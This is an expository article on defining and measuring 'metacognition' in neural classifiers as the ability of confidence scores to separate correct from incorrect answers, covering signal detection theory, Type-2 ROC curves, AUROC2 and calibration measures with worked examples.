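# Metacognition in neural classifiers defined as telling one's own correct decisions from incorrect ones

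## Classifiers, confidence scores and the two kinds of decision

A neural classifier is a neural network that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as scans by diagnosis or emails into spam and not spam. With each answer, it produces numbers that can serve as a measure of confidence. Some researchers call a classifier "metacognitive" when this measure tends to be higher for its right answers than for its wrong ones. Jon-Paul Cacioli uses the word this way in a 2026 preprint and adds that it doesn't imply human-like introspection. The word comes from psychology, as do most of the tools for measuring this property, because psychologists have been asking people how sure they are of their answers since the 1880s.

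### From a photograph to an answer with a score

Suppose a network sorts photographs into cats, dogs and foxes. A photograph enters as a grid of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel in each colour. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds the products and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function to the next layer. The last layer produces one number per class, called a *logit*. Logits can take any value, positive or negative, and only the differences between them matter for what follows.

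Say the logits for one photograph are 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox. The *softmax* function turns them into positive numbers that add up to one. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

p(class k) = exp(logit k) / sum of exp(logit j) over all classes j

Here that gives 0.665 for cat, 0.245 for dog and 0.090 for fox. People usually call these figures probabilities because they lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, but the formula doesn't guarantee that 66.5% of such photographs actually show cats. The class with the largest logit also has the largest softmax probability, so the network's answer is "cat".

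The weights come from training on photographs with known labels. The usual training penalty is *cross-entropy*, which for a single photograph is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the true class. If the animal is a cat, the penalty is −ln 0.665, about 0.41. For a dog it is 1.41, and for a fox 2.41. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the average penalty.

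Cross-entropy loss depends on the probabilities a network assigns, as well as on which class it picks. Suppose a network cannot tell apart the photographs in a blurry batch, of which 70% show cats and 30% show dogs. Putting 0.7 on "cat" for every photograph gives an average loss of 0.61, while putting 0.9 on "cat" gives 0.76, because the loss on each dog is much larger. The network answers "cat" every time in both cases. Minimising the loss therefore pushes the probabilities towards the real frequencies, at least on the training photographs. A large network can also memorise those photographs, and then the loss keeps falling as the probabilities climb towards one, whatever happens on new photographs. The training label is always the animal and never whether the network's answer was wrong, so any ability of the probabilities to flag errors is a by-product of learning about cats and dogs.

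Getting an answer and a confidence score from the network requires choosing a *readout*, a rule that computes both from the network's outputs or the states of its inner layers. The most common readout returns the top class and uses its softmax probability, 0.665 in this example, as the score. Another returns the same class but uses the *confidence margin*, the gap between the best and second-best candidates, which here is 0.420 in probabilities or 1 in logits. A confidence score doesn't need to be a probability, because it only has to rank answers from least to most likely to be correct.

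The choice of readout can change how a network's answers rank by confidence without changing the answers themselves. Suppose one photograph gets probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and another gets 0.45, 0.28 and 0.27. The first answer ranks higher by top probability, but the second ranks higher by margin, the gap between the two largest probabilities, which is 0.17 for the second and 0.01 for the first. One network can therefore have several confidence scores, some better than others at identifying its mistakes.

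### Signal detection and the two-stimulus task

Measuring how well a score picks out mistakes is difficult, and the same difficulty arises in the simpler problem of telling two kinds of stimulus apart. The standard treatment is signal detection theory, a statistical account of decisions based on noisy evidence, which took its modern form in the early 1950s.

Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, explains this with a memory test. Participants study 25 faces, then see them again mixed with 25 new ones and call each face "old" or "new". Participant A calls 21 of the old faces "old", a hit rate of 0.84, and 4 of the new faces "old", a false-alarm rate of 0.16. Participant B says "old" much more freely, with a hit rate of 0.98 and a false-alarm rate of 0.50. A is correct on 84% of the faces and B on 74%, which could suggest that A has the better memory.

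According to the theory, each face produces a feeling of familiarity whose strength varies from face to face. Old faces feel more familiar on average, but some new faces feel familiar and some old ones hardly do. The theory models these strengths as two overlapping normal distributions of equal width, one for new faces and one for old. The participant sets a *criterion*, a level of familiarity above which they say "old". On this account, an error need not be a guess, because a new face can feel familiar enough to exceed the criterion and an old face can fall below it.

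The distance between the means of the two distributions, measured in standard deviations, is called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). It measures sensitivity, or how far apart the evidence keeps the two kinds of stimulus. Maniscalco and Lau (2014), in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, set out how to recover it from the two rates. Put zero midway between the means, so that they lie at +d′/2 and −d′/2, and let c be the criterion. Then

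hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)  and  false-alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Write z for the inverse of Φ, apply it to both rates, and subtract one from the other:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Adding them instead gives the criterion, c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)].

For Participant A, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) about −1, so d′ is 2 and c is 0. For Participant B, the two values are about 2 and 0, so d′ is again 2, but c is −1. If the theory's assumptions hold, the two participants' memories are equally good, and the only difference is that B's criterion is one standard deviation lower. Percentage correct does not separate memory from the criterion.

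Moving the criterion while d′ stays at 2 changes both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. A strict criterion at c = 1 gives a hit rate of 0.50 and a false-alarm rate of 0.02, the middle one gives 0.84 and 0.16, and the lax one gives 0.98 and 0.50. Plotting hit rate against false-alarm rate for every possible criterion produces the *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve. The area under this curve is 0.5 when the two distributions coincide and 1 when they do not overlap. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen old face feels more familiar than a randomly chosen new one, which is about 0.92 for d′ = 2.

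The area under the ROC curve has a practical advantage over d′ because it doesn't require the curve to have a particular shape. The formula for d′ assumes normal distributions of equal width, and Wixted notes that real ROC curves often depart from the shape this assumption predicts. d′ also can't be calculated when a participant makes no errors of one kind, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. Researchers usually get around this by counting half an error, so that 25 hits out of 25 are recorded as 24.5, but this doesn't fix the underlying problem that the test was too short or too easy. Machine-learning researchers routinely use the area to compare classifiers across thresholds.

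A classifier with two classes can be described in almost the same way as the memory test. Subtracting the dog logit from the cat logit gives a single number for each photograph. The network answers "cat" when this number is above zero, so zero is the criterion, and the numbers for the cat photographs and the dog photographs form the two distributions. Training does not aim to make these distributions normal, so whether they are close to normal has to be checked for each network. With two classes, the top probability and the margin both rise with the distance from zero, so they rank the answers identically. The readouts in the earlier example could disagree only because there was a third class.

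### The second task: was that decision right?

Suppose that after the participant classifies each face as old or new, the experimenter asks, "How sure are you?" The participant now also has to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Following an established convention, Maniscalco and Lau call the first task Type 1 and the second Type 2. A *Type-1 decision* is the answer to the task itself, such as "old" or "cat". A *Type-2 judgement* is a judgement about whether that decision was correct.

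Signal detection theory handles the second task by adding criteria to the same axis. A face that feels very familiar gets a confident "old", and one that barely clears the criterion gets a hesitant "old". Faces below the criterion get a "new" that is more confident the further below it they fall. If Participant A reports high confidence whenever the familiarity lies more than one standard deviation from the criterion, the model predicts roughly these counts for the 50 faces.

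| | High confidence | Low confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 25 | 17 | 42 |
| Wrong answers | 1 | 7 | 8 |

About 59% of the correct answers have high confidence (the Type-2 hit rate), as do 14% of the wrong ones (the Type-2 false-alarm rate). These rates can be used to build a second ROC curve for the second task. They measure how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, which is called *Type-2 discrimination*. In this model, it requires only the familiarity signal that produced the answer, because evidence far from the criterion is less often on the wrong side of it.

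Maniscalco and Lau note in a footnote that the analogy between the two tasks is imperfect. A participant choosing between two options should pick the likelier one, and so should always believe the choice is more likely right than wrong. If participants took the question "was that correct?" literally, they would answer "probably yes" every time. Instead, they decide whether the chance of being right exceeds a personal threshold. A cautious person and a brash one can set different thresholds and still be equally good at telling their correct answers from their incorrect ones.

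Another, more basic difference is that the old and new faces are the same for everyone who takes the test, while the correct and incorrect answers vary by participant. Two people, or two networks, that see identical stimuli but make different mistakes are therefore doing different Type-2 tasks, which complicates any comparison between them.

Confidence ratings are much older than this terminology. Charles Peirce and Joseph Jastrow collected them in a study of the 1880s, and in 1911 Henmon concluded that confidence and accuracy generally go together but that "the degree of confidence is not a reliable index of accuracy". Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, trace the label "type 2" to a 1959 paper by Clarke and colleagues, who drew on the new detection theory. That paper also called the two tasks stimulus-conditional and response-conditional, which are clumsier names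 but specify exactly how the tasks differ. According to Rahnev (2021), in *Visual Metacognition*, early vision researchers mostly used confidence ratings to study vision, not as a topic in their own right.

Several later researchers applied the d′ formula to the second table, with right and wrong answers in place of old and new faces. In 2003 Galvin and colleagues showed mathematically why this doesn't work. If the evidence for the two kinds of stimulus is normally distributed with equal widths, the evidence for right and wrong answers cannot be. Participant A's errors, for example, come from the tails of the two bell curves that lie on the wrong side of the criterion, and a tail is not itself a bell curve. The same mathematics determines how good an ideal observer's Type-2 judgements would be at a given d′. Maniscalco and Lau used this in 2012 to build meta-d′, a measure of confidence that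 takes task performance into account. By then, according to Rahnev, the study of confidence in visual tasks had become a field called visual metacognition.

### Two senses of "metacognition"

The term "metacognition" is ambiguous. In its broad sense, it means knowledge and regulation of one's own thinking. The psychologist John Flavell, who popularised the term in 1979, defined it as "knowledge and cognition about cognitive phenomena". Fleming (2024), in *Metacognition and Confidence*, gives the example of a student revising for an exam who wonders whether the material has sunk in, decides that it hasn't and goes back to the books. Forming a belief about one's own mental state, as the student does, is called monitoring, and acting on that belief is called control. The student may also draw on general beliefs about their own memory, such as that they are bad at dates.

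In laboratory research, "metacognition" often has a much narrower meaning. Rahnev defines metacognitive ability as the capacity to give confidence ratings that predict one's own accuracy. Fleming and Lau use "metacognitive sensitivity" for how well a person tells their own correct judgements from incorrect ones, and they distinguish it from metacognitive bias, the general tendency to be sure or unsure. A person who is 95% sure of everything may have high confidence but no sensitivity. In this narrow sense, metacognition is a statistical relation between confidence and accuracy, which an experimenter can compute without knowing how the confidence came about.

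People can have metacognition in the broad sense without having it in the narrow sense. A student might know a good deal about study methods and plan revision sensibly, yet be no surer of their right answers in the exam than of their wrong ones. A classifier can even more easily have one without the other. Fleming distinguishes uncertainty about things in the world, such as the tilt of a line, from confidence in one's own decision about them. With the most common readout, the 0.665 for the cat photograph is both the probability the network assigns to the animal's being a cat and its confidence score for the answer "cat". Such scores may separate the network's right answers from its wrong ones very well, and so meet the narrow sense, even if nothing in the program uses them to look at a photograph again, ask for help or decline to answer.

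## The definition and its hard cases

In *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing*, Cacioli (2026) uses "metacognitive" to mean "Type-2 discrimination of a readout over its own Type-1 correctness". The preprint compares two ways of getting confidence scores from small image classifiers, but the definition fits any system that gives answers and ranks them by confidence.

To put it formally, let x be an input, such as a photograph, and y its label. A readout r returns an answer ŷ(x) and a confidence score s(x). The correctness of the answer is

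A(x) = 1 if ŷ(x) = y, and A(x) = 0 otherwise.

The readout is metacognitive on a test distribution of labelled inputs to the degree that its score s separates the inputs the classifier gets right (A = 1) from those it gets wrong (A = 0). Cacioli measures this separation by the area under the Type-2 ROC curve (AUROC2), which is the probability that a random correct answer has a higher score than a random wrong one, with ties counting half.

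Six photographs are enough to try this out. The table below shows the answers of two readouts of one network, one from its final layer and one from an inner layer. The scores are from the final-layer readout.

| Photograph | Label | Final-layer answer | Final-layer score | Inner-layer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | cat | 0.95 | cat |
| 2 | dog | dog | 0.80 | dog |
| 3 | fox | fox | 0.70 | dog |
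| 4 | dog | fox | 0.60 | dog |
| 5 | cat | cat | 0.55 | dog |
| 6 | fox | dog | 0.40 | cat |

The final-layer readout is right about photographs 1, 2, 3 and 5 and wrong about 4 and 6. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives eight pairs, and the right answer has the higher score in seven of them. In the other pair, photograph 5 (right, 0.55) scores lower than photograph 4 (wrong, 0.60). AUROC2 is therefore 7/8, or 0.875.

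Metacognition under this definition is a matter of degree, with no minimum score. A readout with an AUROC2 of 0.55 and one with 0.95 both separate their correct answers from their incorrect ones, though the second does so much more reliably.

The definition puts very few limits on the score. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, accept any function meant to separate a classifier's failures from its correct answers. That covers softmax probabilities and margins, but also less obvious scores, such as ratings that a model writes. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, asked language models to rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5 and used those ratings as the scores.

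Cacioli (2026), in *K-Way Energy Probes for Metacognition Reduce to Softmax*, describes the idea more loosely, as a network's "ability to estimate its own likelihood of being correct". Estimating a likelihood requires the number itself to be about right, which discrimination does not. In the table, the average score is 0.67, which matches the final-layer readout's accuracy of four in six. Halving every score would lower the average to 0.33 and make the scores poor estimates, but it would preserve their order and therefore AUROC2, so "discrimination" is the more accurate word for what AUROC2 measures. Servajean and Servajean give a more extreme example, in which a participant who reports 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one discriminates perfectly but is far too confident.

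### Labels and test sets

Correctness here means agreement with the label, and labels can be wrong. Suppose photograph 4 shows a fox and its label, "dog", is a mistake. With the right label, the final-layer readout has five right answers and one wrong one, and the wrong one has the lowest score. AUROC2 rises from 0.875 to 1, although the network, its answers and its scores have not changed.

*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) had this problem on a much larger scale. Four language models answered thousands of trivia questions, and a program marked the answers against lists of accepted ones. The program often rejected a correct answer that came inside a longer sentence, which penalised wordy models. It rejected 53% of the answers that human markers judged correct for one model, and 26% for another. With the faulty marks, Mistral-7B-Instruct had the highest AUROC2 of the four, at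 0.855. After Cacioli corrected the program, Mistral's accuracy rose from 43% to 56%, and its AUROC2 fell to 0.792, the third highest. Cacioli withdrew a claim from an earlier version of the preprint that the less accurate models had the more informative confidence. In a later check, 18.4% of the answers that the corrected program rejected were right.

Correctness also differs from familiarity. Jaeger and colleagues imagine a classifier that sorts pictures into apes and bears and is shown a kind of ape that was missing from its training data. The picture is unusual, but the classifier may well answer "ape". A score that flags unusual pictures would mark this right answer as suspect. Many researchers test methods for detecting unusual inputs only on how well they detect those inputs, without regard to whether the classifier's answers are right. Success on such a test therefore doesn't show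 metacognition as defined here.

A classifier's measured metacognition also depends on the test set. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks to flag findings such as pneumonia on chest X-rays from one American hospital, then tested them there, at Stanford Hospital and at two hospitals in Hanoi. One of their candidate scores used heatmaps of the image regions that contributed to a decision, and was higher when the heatmap concentrated more on the chest. For one network, this score's AUROC2 over flagged findings was 0.484 at the training hospital, about chance, and 0.618 in Hanoi.

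Both places used the same network and readout. When Chapagai and colleagues looked at one finding at a time, the typical AUROC2 values were 0.51 and 0.53, so much of the change came from which findings the network flagged in each place and how often each kind of flag was wrong. Label quality may also have contributed, since the training hospital's labels came from automated searches of written reports, while five radiologists agreed on the Hanoi labels. A report that this readout has an AUROC2 of 0.618 is therefore incomplete unless it also names the test set and the source of the labels.

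### Constant scores, perfect classifiers and reversed rankings

A constant score is the simplest hard case. If the final-layer readout gave all six photographs a score of 0.67, every pair would tie and AUROC2 would be 0.5. The score would still be well calibrated, since four of the six answers are right. Cacioli makes the same point with two imaginary language models. Model A reports 90% confidence every time and is right 90% of the time. Model B is right 80% of the time and reports 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Under the definition, Model A has no metacognition, because its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong. Model B's metacognition is perfect, because its scores identify every mistake, even though its average confidence of 88% is too high.

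AUROC2 is undefined for a classifier that makes no mistakes, because there are no wrong answers to pair with the right ones. In the formula that Jaeger and colleagues give, the number of failures appears in the denominator, so the calculation divides by zero. AUROC2 is also undefined when every answer is wrong. A classifier that gets every answer right may still have metacognition, but that test set can't show whether it does.

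Good classifiers come close to this problem in practice. If a classifier gets 999 photographs right and one wrong, AUROC2 depends entirely on how the score for the wrong one ranks against the others. AUROC2 is 1 if that score is the lowest and about 0.5 if it is in the middle. A larger or harder test set would help, although a harder one also changes the test distribution.

Scores can also rank answers backwards. Reversing the order of the six scores in the table would change the AUROC2 from 0.875 to 0.125. A confidence score is supposed to run from least to most likely to be correct, so it makes sense to treat the direction as part of the readout. The reversed readout then does worse than chance, even though it contains as much information as the original and anyone who knew it was reversed could flip it. Flipping it would create a different readout that does well.

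This happened with the heatmap score when Chapagai and colleagues turned to the findings that the network did not flag, where a mistake is a missed finding. The AUROC2 values were 0.351 at the training hospital, 0.300 at Stanford and 0.221 in Hanoi, probably because the network had often picked up real evidence of disease in the chest when it missed a finding, but not enough to cross its threshold. Reversing the score would give 0.649, 0.700 and 0.779.

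Knowing when to flip the score's direction requires labelled cases, though, and the right direction at one hospital can be wrong at another. For flagged findings, Chapagai and colleagues combined the heatmap score with other measures of confidence, using weights fitted at the training hospital. Other things being equal, concentrated heatmaps at that hospital were slightly more often associated with wrong flags, so the heatmap score received a negative weight. In Hanoi, concentrated heatmaps were associated with correct flags, and including the heatmap score lowered AUROC2 by 0.023.

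### Whose answers the score has to track

The definition treats metacognition as a property of a readout, not of a network, which matters when two readouts of the same network disagree. In the table, the inner-layer readout is right about photographs 1, 2 and 4 and wrong about 3 and 5, while the final-layer readout is wrong about photograph 4. Each readout's scores therefore have to be tested against its own right and wrong answers.

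The energy-probe preprint gives a real example, with two readouts of the same network. One picks the class with the highest softmax probability. The other, a K-way energy probe, tries each class in turn and picks the one with the lowest energy, a measure of how badly the network's layers fit together when that class is assumed. Cacioli found that at the end of training, softmax was right on 1,001 of 1,280 test images (78.20%) and the energy probe on 895 (69.92%), so on at least 106 images one readout was right and the other wrong. Because softmax made 279 errors and the energy probe made 385, each readout has its own set of errors to detect and its own AUROC2 value. There is no reason to prefer one of these values over the other as the measure of the network's metacognition.

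Testing the final-layer readout's scores against the inner-layer readout's answers doesn't measure the final-layer readout's metacognition, because the answers aren't its own. In the table, the inner-layer readout has three right answers and three wrong ones, which makes nine pairs. The final-layer scores are higher for the right answer in eight of them, for an area of 0.889, slightly better than the 0.875 they achieve on the final-layer readout's own answers. The 0.889 may be useful, and it suggests that the same photographs are difficult for both readouts.

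"Own" requires the score and the answers to come from the same readout, but it doesn't restrict where the score gets its information. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses the word in the same way, describing its measure as a subject's capacity to tell apart "their own accurate and inaccurate judgments".

An ordinary softmax score is calculated from the photograph and the network's weights by fixed arithmetic, so anyone who has both can calculate the same score. The definition applies regardless of who does the calculation, so it does not require the network to have private access to its own confidence.

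The definition is harder to apply when a second network scores the classifier's answers. Corbière (2022), in *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving*, trained such a network, ConfidNet, for an existing classifier. Its target is the probability that the classifier gave to the *true* class. In the earlier softmax example, the target would be 0.665 if the photograph showed a cat and 0.245 if it showed a dog. A target above one half guarantees that the classifier's answer is right, since no other class can then have a higher probability. The true class of a new photograph is unknown, so ConfidNet estimates this probability from what it learned on labelled examples. Jaeger and colleagues describe ConfidNet as an extension of the classifier. Together, the two networks return an answer and a score for it, so they fit the definition as a single readout.

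Suppose a separate model looks only at the photograph and predicts whether the classifier will get it wrong. However accurate this critic is, its predictions are its own Type-1 decisions, so measuring its metacognition would require confidence scores for those predictions. One could also treat the classifier's answer and the critic's score as the output of a single system and compute AUROC2 for that system.

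That package may not count as a readout of the *classifier*, though, because a readout normally works from a network's outputs or inner states, and the critic uses neither. Cacioli's *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* is stricter, defining metacognitive monitoring in terms of an "internal signal". Either wording excludes the critic because of the source of its score, and the word "own" plays no part. Measuring how much a classifier's score adds to what such an outsider could work out requires a different test.

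### What "operational" means here

An operational definition ties a word to a way of measuring something. In a study of rats, "hungry" might mean "has not eaten for 24 hours". Two laboratories can then agree about which rats are hungry without agreeing about what rats feel. However, calling a rat hungry in this sense doesn't justify every conclusion that the ordinary meaning would.

In the energy-probe preprint, Cacioli records whether the network classified each test image correctly and how large its confidence margin was, then passes these pairs to a standard ROC function in the machine-learning library scikit-learn. The pairs contain no information about how the network arrived at its scores, so two systems that produce the same pairs get the same AUROC2, even if one reviews each answer at length and the other only runs a softmax.

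The preprint *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, first posted in March 2026, applies the same approach to language models. Its score is the average log-probability that a model assigns to the words or word pieces in its answer. Cacioli calls this a fluency measure and denies that it is a purely metacognitive signal in any cognitive sense. The score only has to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, "without requiring a distinct second-order system", meaning a separate part of the model that assesses the rest. Cacioli compares this with research on animals, where experimenters also have to work from behaviour.

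Servajean and Servajean describe their approach as "strictly instrumental and outcome-oriented". They argue that someone managing risk should care whether confidence predicts correct answers, whatever process produces it. They use the word "metacognition" more cautiously than Cacioli, who defines "metacognitive" as this statistical relation, so that a readout with a high AUROC2 is metacognitive by definition. Servajean and Servajean at one point equate metacognition with genuine self-monitoring, and they leave open whether language models have it. Their title refers to measuring only "some aspects" of it. Both positions allow the same experiments, but a critic who says "that isn't really metacognition" contradicts Cacioli's usage and not theirs.

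### Is this only misclassification detection?

Machine-learning researchers already have names for what the definition describes. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) calls it failure prediction and lists misclassification detection as a synonym, and Corbière uses both names. The goal is to reject a classifier's wrong answers and accept its correct ones by accepting only answers whose confidence score reaches some threshold.

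For the same answers and scores, Jaeger and colleagues' AUROC_f equals AUROC2. They give each answer a failure label, 1 − A(x), which is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. For each threshold, they compute the share of right answers that reach it (the Type-2 hit rate) and the share of wrong answers that reach it (the Type-2 false-alarm rate). They plot one against the other and call the area under the curve AUROC_f, with "f" for "failure". The two traditions are also about the same age. Jaeger and colleagues cite a 1957 paper on classifiers that can decline to answer, which is two years older than the label "type 2".

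An obvious objection is that if a hospital's X-ray software has a failure detector with an AUROC_f of 0.68, calling the software metacognitive adds no information. The term may even mislead, because many readers will think of a mind examining itself.

The usual defence of the word "metacognition" is that it connects the topic to psychology, where researchers have spent decades measuring confidence and learning what can go wrong. Servajean and Servajean make a similar argument. AUROC2 depends partly on how good a system is at the main task, so a difference between two systems may reflect their ability at the task rather than their use of confidence. Psychologists already have meta-d′ for this problem. Servajean and Servajean also complain that one group of machine-learning researchers used a close relative of meta-d′ under a different name, which made the connection harder to see.

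The connection could help readers of *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, whose measure applies d′ to the confidence distributions for right and wrong answers. Galvin and colleagues objected to this use of d′, and readers who know their objection will want to check the shape of the distributions before relying on the measure.

The defence is only partly convincing, because machine-learning researchers discovered some of these problems themselves. Corbière, for example, rules out direct comparisons between models because each one "induces its own binary classification problem". Jaeger and colleagues show how such comparisons can favour a bad method. Some ways of improving confidence scores change how the classifier trains, and therefore which answers it gets wrong. If a method makes the classifier worse by adding mistakes that are easy to spot, its AUROC_f can go up. In their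 illustration, three methods give the same images the same scores but get very different results, only because their classifiers fail on different images.

The two fields solve the problem differently. Jaeger and colleagues recommend averaging the error rate among accepted answers over all possible thresholds, which combines accuracy with the quality of the ranking. This suits a hospital that wants as few unnoticed errors as possible, whether through better answers or better warnings. Meta-d′ attempts to remove the effect of accuracy and measure how good the confidence is given how well the system does the task. That question comes from psychology and can't be answered with AUROC_f.

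Borrowed measures can also fail in their new setting. An earlier version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* divided meta-d′ by d′ for language models answering open-ended questions. Cacioli later realised that the calculation forces this ratio close to 1 on such questions, regardless of the model's confidence, and replaced the measure.

People who study failure detection therefore have good reasons to read the psychology of confidence, but those reasons are weaker support for using the word "metacognitive". The phrase "Type-2 discrimination" points readers to the same literature without suggesting that a classifier reflects on its answers. Cacioli has to reject that suggestion in the same sentence that introduces "metacognitive".

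## Scoring the separation: the Type-2 ROC curve

In the six-photograph example, AUROC2 was calculated by counting pairs of answers. AUROC2 is also the area under the Type-2 ROC curve, and drawing that curve shows where the count comes from and what it leaves out.

### Building the curve

Suppose a classifier labels ten photographs. Six answers are right, with confidence scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.40. Four are wrong, with scores of 0.85, 0.55, 0.50 and 0.30.

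Each point on the Type-2 ROC curve comes from choosing a threshold and accepting every answer whose score reaches it. A threshold of 0.60 accepts five of the six right answers, a Type-2 hit rate of 0.83, and one of the four wrong ones, a Type-2 false-alarm rate of 0.25. The whole curve comes from starting with a threshold above 0.95, which accepts nothing, and lowering it past one score at a time.

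| Threshold | Newly accepted answer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | right | 1/6 | 0 |
| 0.90 | right | 2/6 | 0 |
| 0.85 | wrong | 2/6 | 1/4 |
| 0.80 | right | 3/6 | 1/4 |
| 0.70 | right | 4/6 | 1/4 |
| 0.60 | right | 5/6 | 1/4 |
| 0.55 | wrong | 5/6 | 2/4 |
| 0.50 | wrong | 5/6 | 3/4 |
| 0.40 | right | 6/6 | 3/4 |
| 0.30 | wrong | 6/6 | 4/4 |

Plotting the hit rate on the vertical axis against the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis gives a staircase from the bottom left corner to the top right. Each correct answer moves the line up by 1/6, and each incorrect answer moves it right by 1/4.

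Only the moves to the right add area. Each adds a strip that is 1/4 wide and as tall as the hit rate at that point, so the four strips have heights of 2/6, 5/6, 5/6 and 6/6:

AUROC2 = 1/4 × (2 + 5 + 5 + 6)/6 = 18/24 = 0.75

The numbers in the bracket also count the pairs in which a right answer scores higher than a wrong one. Two right answers score higher than the wrong answer at 0.85, five score higher than the one at 0.55, and so on, for a total of 18 out of 24 possible pairs. The same argument works for any number of answers, so the area equals the probability that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one.

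Ratings on a short scale work the same way. With ratings from 1 to 4, *How to measure metacognition* uses each step as a threshold, counting first 2 and above as high confidence, then 3 and above, then only 4. This gives three points between the corners, joined by straight lines.

### Ranking is not calibration

The staircase depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring all ten scores changes 0.95 to 0.9025 and 0.30 to 0.09, but their order stays the same, so the AUROC2 remains 0.75. The mean score falls from 0.655 to 0.473 while accuracy stays at 60%, so average confidence goes from slightly too high to much too low.

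Applying any strictly increasing function to the score leaves AUROC2 unchanged. Psychologists value this property because people differ in how freely they say "very sure". Katyal and Fleming (2024), in *The future of metacognition research*, call AUROC2 a bias-free summary for this reason. They add that it still depends on how well the person does the task itself.

The cost of this property is that AUROC2 contains no information about calibration. The most common measure of calibration is *expected calibration error* (ECE). To calculate it, sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

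ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − mean confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. ECE depends on the choice of bins. For the ten photographs, it is 0.055 with one bin, 0.115 with two bins of equal width, 0.195 with five and 0.345 with ten. The narrow bins hold only one or two answers, so their accuracy must be 0, 0.5 or 1, and large gaps between accuracy and confidence are inevitable.

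A bigger test set reduces this problem but does not always remove it. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked language models to state their confidence from 0 to 100. On one set of exam questions, the same answers and stated confidence from LLaMA-4-Maverick gave an ECE of 0.115 with ten bins of equal width and 0.078 with ten bins holding equal numbers of answers.

The *Brier score* does not use bins. It is the average squared difference between each answer's confidence score and its correctness, counted as 1 if right and 0 if wrong, so lower is better. For the ten photographs it is 0.203, and replacing each confidence score with its square raises it to 0.223.

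Neither measure can stand in for AUROC2. Compare the two extreme cases from the previous section, with an accuracy of 90% in both.

| Confidence reports | AUROC2 | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 90% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.090 |
| 100% if right, 99% if wrong | 1 | 0.099 | 0.098 |

ECE and the Brier score both favour the readout that cannot identify a single mistake. The reason is clearest from a standard way of splitting up the Brier score:

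Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Uncertainty is accuracy times error rate, which is 0.09 for both readouts. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between answers with different scores. It is 0 for the constant readout and 0.09 for the other, the highest value possible at this accuracy. Reliability is a penalty for miscalibration, and it is 0 for the constant readout and 0.098 for the other. The Brier score rewards separation, but here the penalty for overconfidence is slightly larger than the reward.

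### When rescaling changes the order

*Temperature scaling* is a popular way to improve calibration. It divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. A temperature above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together, which helps with an overconfident network. Scaling doesn't change which class has the largest logit, so the network's answers stay the same.

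With three or more classes, dividing the logits by T can change AUROC2. It preserves the order of the logits within each photograph but may change how the photographs rank by confidence margin. With two classes, the margin depends only on the gap between the two logits and always grows with it, so the ranking and AUROC2 stay the same.

| Logits | Margin at T = 1 | Margin at T = 10 |
|---|---|---|
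| 1.4, 0, −2 | 0.589 | 0.0506 |
| 1.5, 0, 0 | 0.537 | 0.0512 |

The margin is the difference between the two largest exponentials divided by the sum of all of them:

margin = [exp(z₁/T) − exp(z₂/T)] / Σ exp(z_j/T)

At T = 1, the third class has about 15% of the probability in the second row and under 3% in the first, so the second row has the smaller margin despite the larger gap between its top two logits. At T = 10, all the exponentials are close to 1 and both sums are close to 3, so the margin is roughly (z₁ − z₂)/(3T). The second row then has the larger margin because its logit gap is 1.5, compared with 1.4 in the first. If the first answer is right and the second wrong, raising the temperature reverses their correct order.

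The top softmax probability has the same weakness. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives a four-class example in which image A has a top probability of 0.45 and image B has one of 0.40. At a temperature of 0.3, these become 0.59 and 0.77, so their order reverses. Image A's second-highest probability is 0.40, while image B's other three classes are each at 0.20. Lowering the temperature increases the top class's advantage much more over classes with far lower probabilities than over close ones.

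In practice the reordering may be slight. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, tried temperature scaling on networks that sort small images into 100 classes. The scaling reduced ECE considerably but barely changed how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks improved the separation more, because it added new information about each image.

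### Ties and coarse scales

When a right and a wrong answer have the same score, the threshold accepts both at once and the curve moves diagonally. Half of the small rectangle that the diagonal crosses lies under the curve, which is why ties get half credit.

Rounding scores creates ties. If the ten photographs get only "high" or "low" confidence, AUROC2 is 19/24 (0.79) when "high" means at least 0.60 and 13/24 (0.54) when it means at least 0.50. Rounding can raise or lower AUROC2 because a tie cuts the credit for a correctly ordered pair from 1 to ½ and raises the credit for a wrongly ordered pair from 0 to ½.

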